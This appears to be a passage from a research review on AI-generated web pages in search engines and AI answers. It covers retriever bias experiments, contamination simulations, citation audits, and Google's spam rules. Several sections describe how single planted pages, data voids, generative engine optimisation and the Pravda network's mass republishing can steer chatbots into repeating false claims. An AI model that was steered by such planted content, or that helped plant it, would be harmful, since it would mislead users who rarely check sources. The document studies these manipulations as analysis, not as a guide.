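Bevendorff and colleagues ran the same queries on Google, through Startpage, and on Bing. Among the sites that appeared most often, 9% were spam on Startpage and 23% on Bing, so Google was probably better at filtering out commercial spam in 2022 and 2023. It is unknown whether Google is also better with AI-generated text, because no study in the table ran the same queries and the same detector on both engines. The differences in the published results are small enough that differences in method alone could explain them.

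### From position to filtering

Visokay and colleagues found that AI-generated text is most common on domains with few links. Links help a page to rank, so AI-generated pages would rank lower on average even if search engines ignored how a text was written. A low position is therefore not enough to show that a search engine recognises AI-generated text and demotes it. Graphite's paired test compares articles for the same keyword but does not match the sites' links or age. Law thinks lower quality is the more likely explanation for the lower rankings, but he acknowledges that sites full of AI-generated text may be newer or have less authority. His data cannot show which explanation is right.

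Many of the AI-dominant sites in Bing's results are older than ChatGPT, and some may hold positions that they earned with human-written pages. Their near-equal ranks could therefore be the result of an established reputation offsetting a penalty on the AI text.

Audits also miss pages that a search engine has already removed. An audit in early 2023 might have found Causal's copies of Exceljet articles near the top of Google's results, while one in late 2024 would have found almost none of them and no sign that they had been there. If a search engine deleted 900 of 1,000 AI-dominant sites and the remaining 100 ranked as well as other sites, an audit would find no difference in position. The same would happen if the engine moved those 900 sites to the fifth page of results, because auditors usually stop at the second.

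The share of AI-dominant sites left in Bing's results gives a rough limit on how many Bing removes. If Bing had removed nine in ten, 61% of the sites competing for these queries would have had to be AI-dominant for 13.6% to remain. If it had removed half, the figure would be 24%. He and Govindan found 7.3% in Common Crawl overall and 25% among sites first archived in early 2025. The sites competing for how-to queries may contain more AI-generated text than the web as a whole, but many of them are old, so Bing probably removed fewer than half of the AI-dominant ones.

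Law tried to measure the pages that never reach Google's results. He sampled a million pages from Ahrefs' crawl, one per domain, and about 100,000 had enough text to check. He counted a page as indexed if it ranked for some keyword, had appeared in Google's results since January 2026, or turned up in a search limited to its address. Google had indexed 49.3% of pages with little AI-generated text and 40.4% of pages that were at least 80% AI-generated. Search Engine Journal notes that these are minimum figures, since an indexed page may not meet any of these criteria. The nine-point gap would be far wider if Google excluded pages just for being AI-generated.

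The largest gap was in impressions, the number of times a page appears in someone's search results. In a separate sample, pages with less than 50% AI-generated text received two to three times as many impressions as the others. Heavily AI-generated pages seem to lose most of their visibility by appearing for fewer or less popular searches, which audits of the top ten miss. Law found no sudden fall in their impressions over the year to June 2026, but he selected only pages that were still live, so his sample also excluded sites that had collapsed and closed.

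## Experiments on whether ranking systems favour AI-generated text

Unlike audits, experiments can show whether a ranking system responds to the writing itself, because they hold links, age and topic constant. Researchers have a language model rewrite human-written passages without changing their meaning, mix both versions in one collection and check which version a retriever ranks higher.

### Two versions of every passage

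Most later work builds on an experiment by Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. The experiment used two collections with known correct answers. SciFact has 5,183 scientific abstracts and 300 queries, and NQ320K has 109,739 Wikipedia passages and 7,830 questions. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, rewrote every passage in both. Annotators compared 50 pairs from each collection without knowing which version was the original, and judged the two versions equally relevant in all 50 SciFact pairs and 49 of the NQ320K pairs.

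In the mixed collections, neural retrievers tended to put the AI version first. ANCE, one of the four tested, ranked a correct AI version first for 24.7% of SciFact queries and a correct human version first for 15.3%. For the remaining queries, a wrong passage came first. Dai and colleagues report the gap as

Δ = (H − A) / [½ (H + A)]

where H and A are the scores for human and AI versions, here 15.3 and 24.7. This gives −47%, which sounds enormous. A more intuitive figure is the AI version's share of the wins, A / (H + A), which is 62%, where 50% would mean no preference. Across the four neural retrievers and both collections, the AI share was between 52% and 63%.

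The preference was stronger in re-rankers, the slower models that reorder a retriever's best candidates. With monoT5, the AI version had 67% of the wins on SciFact. BM25, the standard term-based method, favoured the human version, with AI shares of 44% on SciFact and 46% on NQ320K. BM25's split was exactly even when ChatGPT did the rewriting.

### Scoring by words and by meaning

Suppose someone searches for "how to peel a boiled egg" and the collection holds two versions of one passage. The human version is "To peel a boiled egg, crack it all over, then peel it under cold water." The AI version is "Removing the shell from a hard-cooked egg is easier if you tap it gently and peel it under cool running water."

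BM25 adds up a score for each query word that appears in the passage. With a typical setting, and ignoring its adjustment for length, the score for a word that appears t times is

weight × 2.2t / (1.2 + t)

Rarer words have higher weights. Suppose the weights are 3 for "peel", 2.5 for "boiled", 2 for "egg" and 0 for the other words. The human version uses "peel" twice, which raises that word's score from 3 to 4.1, so its total is 4.1 + 2.5 + 2 = 8.6. The AI version lacks "boiled" and scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the human version ranks higher. But if the query were "removing the shell from a hard-cooked egg", the human version would match only "egg" and rank lower.

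A neural retriever compares lists of numbers that represent the query and each passage. These lists have hundreds of entries with no clear labels, but a simplified example can use three, standing for eggs, peeling and polished prose. The query is (0.9, 0.8, 0.1), the human version is (0.9, 0.8, 0.2) and the AI version is (0.9, 0.8, 0.6). Multiplying the matching entries and adding the results gives 1.47 for the human version and 1.51 for the AI version. The two passages mean the same thing, but the AI version ranks higher because polish slightly raises the score.

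The wording of the query also has a large effect in practice. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, tested four term-based methods on eight collections. With queries that people wrote, all 32 combinations of method and collection favoured human text. After GPT-4 reworded the queries, 16 of the 32 favoured AI text. The preference correlated strongly (0.93 to 0.96) with how similar the queries' vocabulary was to that of each group of passages. Term-based search therefore seems to have no fixed preference for human authors. This matters for AI answers because the model often writes the search queries itself.

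Huang and colleagues also criticised earlier studies for measuring bias using only passages labelled relevant, because most collections have many unlabelled passages. In an invented example, human passages hold six of the top ten places, including the first two, but the usual measure gives AI text the higher score, 0.93 against 0.68. They proposed instead counting which source holds each place.

### Is predictability the cause?

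Dai and colleagues suggested that neural retrievers favour AI text because it has low perplexity, meaning that a language model can predict it easily. These retrievers are usually built from language models, so predictable text might be easier for them to match.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Perplexity Trap* by having Llama 2 rewrite passages at different temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words. Rewrites made at lower temperatures were more predictable (they had lower perplexity), and ANCE gave them higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was stronger than −0.8 on all three collections, but the researchers calculated it from averages over all the passages at each temperature, which hides most of the variation between individual passages.

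Their second test was a two-stage regression. The first stage predicted a passage's perplexity from whether a person or a model wrote it, and the second related the retriever's score to that prediction. Ten of the 18 estimates were statistically significant, and all ten had the expected sign. On SCIDOCS, a collection of scientific papers, only one of six was significant. Wang and colleagues call the effect relatively weak but think it is strong enough to change rankings.

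The regression is weaker evidence than it looks. It starts from a yes-or-no variable, whether AI or a human wrote the text, so its estimate is the gap in scores between the two kinds of text divided by the gap in their perplexity. That estimate would be the same even if the retriever were responding to length or vocabulary. The temperature test is better evidence because a model wrote every version, although changing the temperature affects more than predictability.

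Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, measured perplexity with the retriever's own network and checked how often the more predictable of a passage's two versions scored higher. If perplexity caused the bias, this should happen well over half the time. For Contriever, a retriever that Dai and colleagues had also tested, it happened for 42% of SciFact pairs, and for 46% after further training.

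### The role of training data

Xion and Nejdl first repeated the original experiment with the same collections and got the same results. They then noticed that every retriever in the experiment had been trained on MS MARCO, a Microsoft collection of search questions paired with passages that people marked as relevant. Contriever also exists in a version without this training, so they could test the two versions separately and then train the version without it on other data.

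| Contriever's last training data | AI share of wins, SciFact | AI share of wins, NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| No relevance labels | 45% | 45% |
| MS MARCO | 56% | 56% |
| Human passages from the same collection | 54% | 26% |
| AI rewrites from the same collection | 64% | 62% |

The same retriever can favour either human or AI-generated text, depending on its training. On NQ320K, all four retrievers that Xion and Nejdl trained on human passages came to favour human text.

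Their claim that MS MARCO training consistently shifts retrievers towards AI text is too strong, though. They tested four retrievers on two collections, and three of the eight results moved towards human text. Seven of the eight favoured AI text after training, but some had favoured it even more before. The researchers trained three of the retrievers on MS MARCO themselves, and these also became worse at finding correct passages. On SciFact, two of them put a correct passage first only about a fifth as often as before. The Contriever comparison is more reliable because it uses a published version that still works well.

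A larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), supports the main point. It tested 13 neural retrievers on 14 collections from *Cocktail*, a benchmark by Dai, Liu and colleagues. It counted whether human or AI text held each of the top five places, giving higher places more weight, so the result does not depend on relevance labels. The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured AI text in all 70 combinations of retriever and collection, but often only slightly, with AI text holding 54% of the weighted places in the median case.

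General-purpose retrievers, which learn from a broader mixture of data, were inconsistent. GTE favoured AI text on 13 of the 14 collections, while BCE favoured human text on 12. Huang and colleagues also took three retrievers that had never seen relevance labels and trained them on MS MARCO. After training, 34 of the 42 results had moved towards AI text, and 38 favoured it. The AI rewrites were often shorter than the originals, but lengthening them did not remove the preference.

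The proposed mechanism is that the relevant passages in MS MARCO are slightly more predictable than the others and use slightly rarer words, differences that have nothing to do with the question. AI rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to reward these features in training will also reward AI text. In the egg example, the retriever has learned to count the third number. Huang and colleagues reduced the preference by removing the part of each list that reflected these differences, which would leave both egg passages with a score of 1.45.

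Perplexity alone accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in the retrievers' scores. Its correlation with those scores was between −0.02 and −0.03 over 57.6 million pairs of queries and passages. Low perplexity is probably one of several surface features that retrievers learn to reward.

Not every neural system favours AI text. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) reports that a language model judging the relevance of 4,000 query-passage pairs did not rate AI rewrites higher than the originals, even though the rewriter and the judge came from the same model family. The researchers tested only this combination and say that others might behave differently.

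### Filling the pool with AI-generated pages

A slight preference could have a large effect if AI-generated pages keep accumulating. Chen, He and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Spiral of Silence*, using 200 questions from each of four question-answering datasets. Five language models answered each question from memory, and the researchers added the answers to the collection being searched. The models then answered again using whatever the retriever found, and the researchers added those answers too. They ran ten rounds with ten different search set-ups.

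After the first round, AI text made up 81% to 86% of the top five results for one neural retriever and 20% to 58% for BM25. After ten rounds, human text had fallen below 10% of the top 50 on every dataset. Adding AI text usually improved search results at first, because many of the models' answers were right. But between the first round and the last, the share of questions with a correct answer in the top five fell by about a fifth on the two datasets reported in detail.

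The accuracy of the models' answers hardly changed. When a model could answer a question correctly, its correct texts filled the search results. Search got worse mainly on questions the models were already getting wrong, because their wrong texts pushed correct human-written ones down the results. A person reading those results would lose the chance to find the right answer.

The fall in human text is weaker evidence of retriever bias than it seems. If each round added five AI texts per question, ten rounds would add 50, enough to fill the top 50 results. The AI texts were also written for that exact question, while nobody added any human text. Almost any retriever that looks for relevant text would then return mostly AI text.

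In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) ran a simulation closer to a content farm. For each of 1,000 questions, they downloaded ten pages from Google's results. They then had a small, cheap model write 20 articles by combining these pages and working in their distinctive keywords, and added the articles one at a time. They compared BM25 with a ranker that uses a language model.

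| AI share of pool | AI share of top ten, BM25 | AI share of top ten, model-based ranker | Correct answers, BM25 | Correct answers, model-based ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 43% | 45% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68% | 76% | 69.1% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81% | 80% | 67.7% | 70.2% |

A random choice from the final pool would already give a top ten that is 67% AI-generated, so the rankers added 13 or 14 percentage points. That increase may reflect accuracy, since a stronger model judged 67% of the AI articles factually correct, compared with 52% of the Google pages. The result therefore does not show that either ranker favours AI text of equal quality. The experiment also shows that answer accuracy can stay level even when nearly all the evidence comes from rewritten copies.

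Yu and colleagues then repeated the simulation with articles that a model had deliberately filled with plausible errors. These made up 14% to 24% of BM25's top ten results and less than 0.1% of the model-based ranker's. A language model wrote both sets of articles, so the model-based ranker was clearly responding to something other than authorship. But the misleading articles had not borrowed material from the Google pages, so they may have matched the questions less well. Answer accuracy with BM25 fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, and the answers almost never cited a misleading article.

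Neither simulation includes new human writing, and nor does the similar set-up described in *RAG Collapse* (2026), in which a model's own texts join the pool and compete with the original references. The researchers say that modelling new human writing would mean guessing too many numbers, and they expect AI text to take a growing share of the web anyway. That is a reasonable guess about direction, but without new human writing the simulations cannot predict how far or how fast human pages would fall in a real search engine.

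### New sites built as a test

The search software company SE Ranking tested how AI-generated articles perform on Google. In November 2024 it launched 20 new domains with 100 unedited articles each. According to SE Ranking's *How AI-generated content performs in search*, Google indexed about 71% of the pages in the first month, and 80% of the sites already ranked for at least 100 queries. The pages appeared in search results over 122,000 times and received 244 clicks.

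PPC Land's *SE Ranking study shows AI content disappears from search after 3 months*, which covered SE Ranking's first report in August 2025, reported that the AI-generated articles disappeared completely from Google's results after three months. Search Engine Land's *How AI-generated content performs in Google Search*, which followed the sites for 16 months, also found that rankings collapsed within months.

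These sites would have been a poor business. At two cents an article and $10 a domain, the network would have cost $240. If each click brought one page view and advertising paid $5 per thousand views, it would have earned $1.22 in the first month.

SE Ranking also published six AI-assisted articles on its own established blog. Between June 2024 and July 2025, they appeared in search results almost 555,000 times and received more than 2,300 clicks. Three were in Google's top ten when the company reported its results. The six articles received over nine times as many clicks in about a year as the 2,000 articles did in their first month.

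The two groups differed in at least two ways, because the blog had an established reputation and people had worked on its articles. Search Engine Land blames the collapse on a lack of authority, original insight and signs of trust. SE Ranking did not test this by publishing human-written articles on equally new domains, and those might also have struggled. Causal's copies of Exceljet articles suggest that the site matters a great deal. Nobody reviewed those either, yet they drew visitors for about 18 months on an existing company's domain.

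### What carries over to Google and Bing

The retriever experiments apply most directly when two pages contain the same information and present it equally well. Content farms create such pairs when they rewrite a competitor's articles. But the original usually has more links and a longer history, and a retriever that picks the AI version slightly more than half the time would often not make up for that. Most pages in real search results differ in content, and those differences will matter more than polish.

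It is uncertain whether the ranking systems inside Google and Bing favour AI text, human text or neither. Training on MS MARCO pushes retrievers towards AI text, but training on other human-written data had the opposite effect in Xion and Nejdl's tests, and outsiders cannot inspect the search engines' training data. The experiments also relied on older models such as Llama 2. The detector Binoculars cannot separate text by several 2026 models from human writing, so text by these models may have lost whatever advantage low perplexity gave text by older ones.

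He and Govindan found that AI-dominant sites ranked slightly below other sites on Bing, so the audits show no sign of a large advantage for AI-generated text. Retrievers could still slightly favour such text, with the effect hidden by the sites' weaker links or by spam filtering.

The simulations are further from real search. The lowest nonzero contamination level in Yu and colleagues' main results is 33% of the pool, more than twice the share of classified sites in Bing's results that were AI-dominant. In real search, Google also removes near-duplicates and spam, and people keep publishing new pages. The simulations are a better guide to narrow queries, where a farm may publish more pages than everyone else combined and there are few other human pages to replace those it pushes down.

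Training could increase a small preference for AI-generated text. As AI-generated pages become more common, a search engine that learns from its own results will have more of them marked as relevant in its training data. In Xion and Nejdl's experiment, replacing human passages with AI rewrites in Contriever's training data raised AI text's share of wins on NQ320K from 26% to 62%. The replacement was complete, so a gradual change on the web would have a smaller effect. Search engines could limit the effect by checking that relevant and irrelevant pages in their training data are similar in style.

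## Audits and manipulation tests of AI answers

An AI answer still depends on a retriever, so whatever helps a page rank can also help it get into the answer. But a language model now generates the search queries, selects from the retrieved pages and writes the answer, and each of these steps gives a weak page another way to influence what the user reads.

### From question to citation

When ChatGPT searches the web to answer a question, it first rewrites the question as one or more search queries. *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to the browser while it answered 80 questions, each asked 20 times. GPT-5.5 Instant ran an average of 1.45 searches per question and never searched for the user's exact words. GPT-5.4 Thinking, tested on fewer questions, ran almost 12. As with Google's query fan-out, each extra search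 gives a content farm's page another chance to match.

The retriever then returns candidate pages, about 23 per question for GPT-5.5 Instant, and the model cites six or seven. Pages with long excerpts were cited more often. About 17% of the cited excerpts had at least 500 characters, compared with 2% of the uncited ones, though length may be a sign of something else that leads the model to cite a page.

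The model writes its summary from the pages it retrieves and from what it learned in training. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) found that every page ChatGPT cited came from its own search, but 46% of its brand mentions had no supporting page. A false claim can therefore reach an answer through a retrieved page or through the training data, but only the retrieved page can appear as a link.

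Pages can also go uncited because of malformed code, text cut off before the model reads it, or content that does not fit what the user wanted, according to *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (2026). A farm that publishes short articles from one clean template should avoid most of these problems.

Asking a chatbot the same question again often brings up different pages. Researchers measure the overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of pages in both lists divided by the number in either. Two runs of one question on GPT-5.5 Instant averaged 0.29, equivalent to two lists of 20 pages with nine in common. Of all the candidate pages that Jiang and colleagues saw for a question over 20 runs, 44.5% came up only once, so auditors can conclude little from a single chatbot session. Google's results and OpenAI's API together contained only 26% of the pages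 that GPT-5.5 Instant cited, so audits that use an API may miss much of what ChatGPT's users see.

### AI-generated pages among the citations

Allaham and Diakopoulos avoided that problem in *Synthetic Sources?* by using the chatbots' own websites. They asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions from real users (280 on the environment, 257 on health and 175 on politics). The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram classified 3,056 of those 19,154 pages, or 16%, as AI-generated.

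The true share is probably higher, because Pangram seems to miss between 12% and 31% of articles on known AI slop sites. Correcting for these misses gives a share of 18% to 23%.

Copilot had the highest share of AI-generated citations at 27.8%, followed by Gemini at 14.7%, Perplexity at 9.4% and ChatGPT at 7.3%. These figures seem too low to match the overall 16%, apparently because they are shares of all cited pages, including those the researchers could not read. ChatGPT cited 10,453 pages, of which 765 were AI-generated. If 73% of the pages it cited were readable, as in the whole sample, its share of readable pages would be about 10%. The other shares would rise too, and Copilot would still be well ahead. Microsoft runs both Copilot and Bing, and Bing let through more commercial spam than Google in the product-review study of 2022 and 2023. That might explain Copilot's high share, but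 nobody has tested it.

Nearly all the AI-generated pages were on rarely cited domains. The 25 most-cited domains, led by Wikipedia, received 23.8% of all citations but held only about 3% of the AI-generated pages. The rest came from at most 1,754 other domains, most of which had just one such page. A blocklist would therefore do little, since blocking the 35 domains with the most AI-generated pages would remove only a quarter of those pages. Those 35 domains include Reddit and PubMed Central. Factually.co, which calls itself an "AI-powered research tool" and says on its home page that "Accuracy is hard," is also among them, with 28 pages.

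Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether the AI-generated pages were accurate, and such pages are not necessarily false. They also did not run the same questions through an ordinary search engine, so their audit cannot show whether AI answers rely on AI-generated pages more than ranked results do. Graphite's figures for 2025 suggest at most a small difference, with AI-generated articles making up 18% of those cited by chatbots and 14% of those in Google's results.

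### AI Overviews and the results below them

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, a 2026 paper by Grossman, Liu and colleagues for SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval, directly compares sources, though not AI-generated text. The researchers assembled 11,500 queries, of which 5,000 were real searches and the rest included shopping terms, debate questions, local searches and requests for explanations from Reddit. On 7 and 8 December 2025, they collected Google's first page of ranked results and any AI Overview for each query, using a service that imitated a phone in Newark, New Jersey. They also put every query to Gemini 2.5 Flash with Google Search switched on.

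An AI Overview appeared on 51.5% of the real searches. The share was 94.6% for the Reddit questions and 17.4% for plain product keywords. In a separate set of trending topics it was 8.1%, and the researchers suspect that Google shows fewer overviews where facts are still unsettled.

Studies of people's own browsing give much lower figures. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* found that 18% of searches in March 2025 produced a summary. SparkToro's *Less than One Third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) put the figure at just over 20% for early 2026. Google's expansion of the feature cannot explain the gap with SparkToro's later figure. The mix of queries probably matters more, since people make many short searches, and Pew found summaries on only 8% of searches of one or two words. A fifth is therefore the better estimate of how often Google's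 users see an AI Overview, though half may be closer for the informational queries that farms write for.

The Overviews and the ranked results mostly used different pages. Each listed about nine sources, so their average Jaccard similarity of 0.18 means they typically shared about three. Gemini and the Overviews overlapped even less, at 0.11, although Google makes both. Random variation does not explain these low scores, because two Overviews collected at the same time for the same query scored 0.66.

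The AI answers also cited less popular sites. The first ranked result belonged to one of the world's 1,000 most popular sites for 52.7% of queries, compared with 40.0% for the first source in an AI Overview and 32.6% for Gemini's first source. The gap between Overviews and ranked results shrinks to 1.3 percentage points when all sources are counted, but Google shows only three sources until the user asks for more.

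When reputable publishers block AI systems from using their pages, weaker pages face less competition for citations. Gemini never cited 21 large publishers, including the New York Times, Reuters and Nature, which turned out to block the use of their pages for Gemini. AI Overviews can still use blocked sites, but it cites them less often than they appear in ranked results.

Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, reached the opposite conclusion about popularity. They ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and 2025, collecting results for 243 countries, and found that AI search linked to the 1,000 most visited sites more often than ranked results did, and to obscure sites less often. The two studies used different queries and measures of popularity. Geography may matter too, because ranked results outside the United States may include many local sites that count as obscure on a worldwide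 list, and AI answers may link to large international sites instead. Neither study tested this explanation.

The disagreement matters because AI-generated text is most common on domains with few links. AI Overviews should expose users to more of it than the search results below them if Grossman and colleagues are right, and to less if Aral and colleagues are right, but neither group ran a detector for AI-generated text.

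A single satirical post may be enough to put a false claim in an AI Overview. In one example from Grossman and colleagues, an Overview named Jake Paul the winner of his boxing match against Anthony Joshua hours before it was due to start. The Overview cited several sources, but only one contained the claim, a Facebook post from a satirical sports account.

### Optimising pages for AI answers

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means writing or placing pages so that AI answers cite or repeat them. Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024. According to Chen and Koudas, the 2024 method rewrites a page to make it more visible in an answer that a model writes from a given set of sources. This measures only the last steps of the process, because the model has already been given the page. Chen and Koudas also cite a later benchmark in which most such methods were useless or harmful,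 while conventional search optimisation still worked.

Chen and Koudas tracked real citations by putting 651 questions about US home internet to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity every day from June to September 2026, collecting 396,188 citations. Consultants often advise publishers to add lists of frequently asked questions, summary boxes, author details and hidden code that describes the page. Overall, pages with a question list had 18.1% more citations than pages without one, but such lists are most common on sites that get cited often anyway. When Chen and Koudas compared pages only with others on the same site, pages with a question list had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the effects of the other three practices also disappeared.

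Matching the question did still predict citations. A page whose best paragraph was one standard deviation closer in meaning to users' questions had 15.5% more citations than other pages on its site. This favors the narrow pages that content farms publish, but the advantage is modest. All page features together explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations within a site, while its search results explained 32%.

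Citations were also short-lived. Of the variation in ChatGPT's citations among a site's pages, 40% persisted after two weeks and only 14% after ten weeks. An operator would have to keep publishing to keep its place. The researchers used small models through programming interfaces, so the exact figures may not hold for the chatbots that most people use. They found the same pattern in a second market, business software from small vendors.

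### The hot-dog champion

In 2026 the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain tested whether one page could change what AI systems tell people. He wrote an article on his personal website about technology journalists who excel at eating hot dogs, ranked himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota that never happened. Within a day Google and ChatGPT were repeating its claims as fact, as he explained in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A second article, about traffic police who are good with hula hoops, also worked. The interviewer entered the query during the recording and got an AI Overview featuring the officers Germain had invented.

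Both subjects were data voids, since nobody else had written about them. An ordinary search engine would probably also have put Germain's page first, but the user would have seen that the champion's own website was the source. With an AI answer, the user has to follow the link to see this.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then published an article to try to take the title, but failed. Germain thinks his claim had an advantage because his BBC story and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC story explained that it was false. This single failed attempt is consistent with the idea that the first person to fill a data void can exploit it most easily.

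A made-up winner for a query like "best laptop" would have to compete with thousands of pages and with the model's existing associations with brands. When Chen and Koudas gave models products with identical facts, changing the brand names changed the ranking in line with those associations. Answers about obscure products are easier to manipulate. Germain mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind and, in about 44% of cases, cited a list in which a company had ranked itself first. In May 2026, Google extended its spam policies to cover the manipulation of AI answers, as Gizmodo reported in *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*.

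### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 sites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. It works like a content farm, but its purpose is political. It has hardly any readers. One of its English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year and suggested that they were intended for AI systems, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

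Two audits in the spring of 2025 tested whether it was working, and their headline results differ by a factor of more than six. The first was NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The second was by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
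|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Prompts | 15 false claims, each in three styles | 13 yes-or-no questions, five of them on NewsGuard's claims |
| Answers | 450 | 416 |
| Wording | A neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and an attempt to elicit misinformation | Neutral questions only |
| What counts as repeating a claim | Repeating it, even with a caveat | Confirming it |
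| Answers that repeated a claim | 33.55% | 5% |
| Answers that linked to the network | 12.4% | 8% |

The wording of the prompts could explain most of the gap. If the neutral third of NewsGuard's prompts had produced false claims 5% of the time, the other two thirds would have had to produce them 48% of the time to reach the overall average. That is plausible for prompts designed to mislead a chatbot, but NewsGuard reported only overall percentages, so outsiders cannot check this.

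One claim in both audits shows the effect of wording. NewsGuard asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which presupposes a ban that never happened, and six of ten chatbots repeated the claim. Alyukov and colleagues asked whether he had banned it, and their appendix records no links to the network in the answers. But even when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether fighters of Ukraine's Azov battalion had burned an effigy of Trump, four of ten chatbots repeated the claim.

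Timing may have contributed, since Alyukov and colleagues ran their prompts on 22 April, almost seven weeks after NewsGuard published its audit. In between, AI companies could have blocked the sites, and news coverage of the audit could have filled some of the data voids. In an informal retest that November, UTS (2025), an Australian university, found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected the Truth Social and effigy claims and linked to fact-checkers.

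The counting rules matter less. In the second audit, 34 answers linked to the network, four of which used the link to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 described conflicting reports, which NewsGuard might have counted as misinformation. Counting all 30 as misinformation would raise the 5% only to about 12%, although this leaves out any answers that repeated a claim with a caveat and no link.

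The audits are much closer on how often chatbots linked to the network. Alyukov and colleagues asked three questions about widely debunked claims, and no answer to these linked to the network. Without those questions, the rate in their audit is 10.6%, not far below NewsGuard's 12.4%. All the links in their audit came from two chatbots, 28 from Copilot and six from Grok.

Alyukov and colleagues conclude that data voids, not grooming, explain the links. They argue that successful grooming would have produced links for all kinds of prompts, but links appeared only for narrow claims with little other coverage. The choice of prompts weakens this argument, because five of them copied claims found only in the network's own stories, which made links likely from the start. A flood of propaganda would also be expected to succeed first where nothing competes with it. Lawfare points out that disinformation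 can exploit data voids, so both explanations could hold, with the void explaining why a chatbot retrieves a page and grooming explaining why someone put it there. The researchers reply that the network copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media cover the subject, which suggests that it is not specifically targeting voids.

Counting links also cannot reveal grooming through training data, because a model that had absorbed a false claim could repeat it without citing anything. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported false claims in the second audit but never linked to the network. Those answers may have come from its training data, other websites or error. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, which many developers use for training, contains pages from the network. Models could therefore have learned from those pages, but this finding does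 not show that their answers changed as a result.

The evidence indicates that chatbots cited the network mostly on narrow claims that reliable outlets had not covered, and that a person asking a neutral question about a well-known event was unlikely to encounter it. NewsGuard's 33% measures how chatbots respond to adversarial testing and is a poor estimate of what ordinary users see.

### How rarely readers open the source

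A link in an AI answer protects readers only if they follow it. Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and reran their Google searches in April to see which ones produced an AI summary. On pages with a summary, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits and on a link inside the summary in 1%. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

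The summaries may not have caused the whole difference. They appear mostly on questions, and some people who asked them might have found what they needed in the result snippets anyway. Pew also recorded only the first three links in each summary, so the 1% may be slightly too low.

SparkToro, a company that sells audience research software, found that 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click, up from 60.45% in 2024. The two figures come from different panels of users, and Search Engine Land's *Google zero-click searches hit 68% in early 2026* (2026) notes that the study does not isolate the effect of AI Overviews. Using SparkToro's own numbers for a rough estimate, if Overviews appear on a fifth of searches and cut clicks on those searches by 60%, they lower the overall click rate by 12%, which accounts for nearly five points of the 7.6-point rise in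 zero-click searches. Google's defence is about total clicks, which could hold steady if people search more, but Search Engine Journal points out that Google has published no data to support this.

Farms that depend on advertising lose income when they get fewer clicks. With ten monthly views per article, the example farm described earlier recovers its costs in four and a half months. If its clicks fell from 15 to 8 per hundred searches, it would need more than eight months. Citations in AI summaries make up for little of this loss. A summary seen 1,000 times sends about ten visitors to its sources, or roughly three to each if it cites three. At $5 per thousand views, each source earns less than two cents, which is about what it costs to generate the page.

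Operators who want to sell something or spread a claim do not need readers to visit their sites, because the AI answer itself delivers the message. Readers open a source in the summary to check it only 1% of the time.

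## Enforcement by search providers and its measured effects

Since readers seldom open the sources behind an answer, a search engine's filters are their main protection against content farms. Google has published detailed rules against such sites, and it announced four spam updates in 2026, up from one in 2025. Outsiders can judge the effects of this enforcement only from changes in rankings and traffic, which usually have several possible causes.

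### Google's rules

Google's older rule covered "automatically generated content". In April 2022 John Mueller, who answers site owners' questions for Google, said this rule applied to text written by machine learning, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*. In February 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google said that appropriate use of AI did not break its rules, but that automation used mainly to manipulate rankings did.

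On 5 March 2024 Google broadened its old rule on automated content into a ban on scaled content abuse, which applies whether people, software or both produced the pages. Google explained in *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) that it was no longer always clear whether low-quality text came purely from automation. It also added bans on expired domain abuse and site reputation abuse.

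Judging pages by their purpose avoids the problems of a rule against AI-generated text, which would depend on imperfect detectors, penalise useful pages and miss content farms that pay freelancers, as eHow did. But Google has to infer purpose from signs such as volume, copying and how little a page adds, and it has never published a page count or publishing rate that triggers its rule. A shop owner who asks a chatbot for 300 product guides therefore cannot tell in advance whether the guides will break it.

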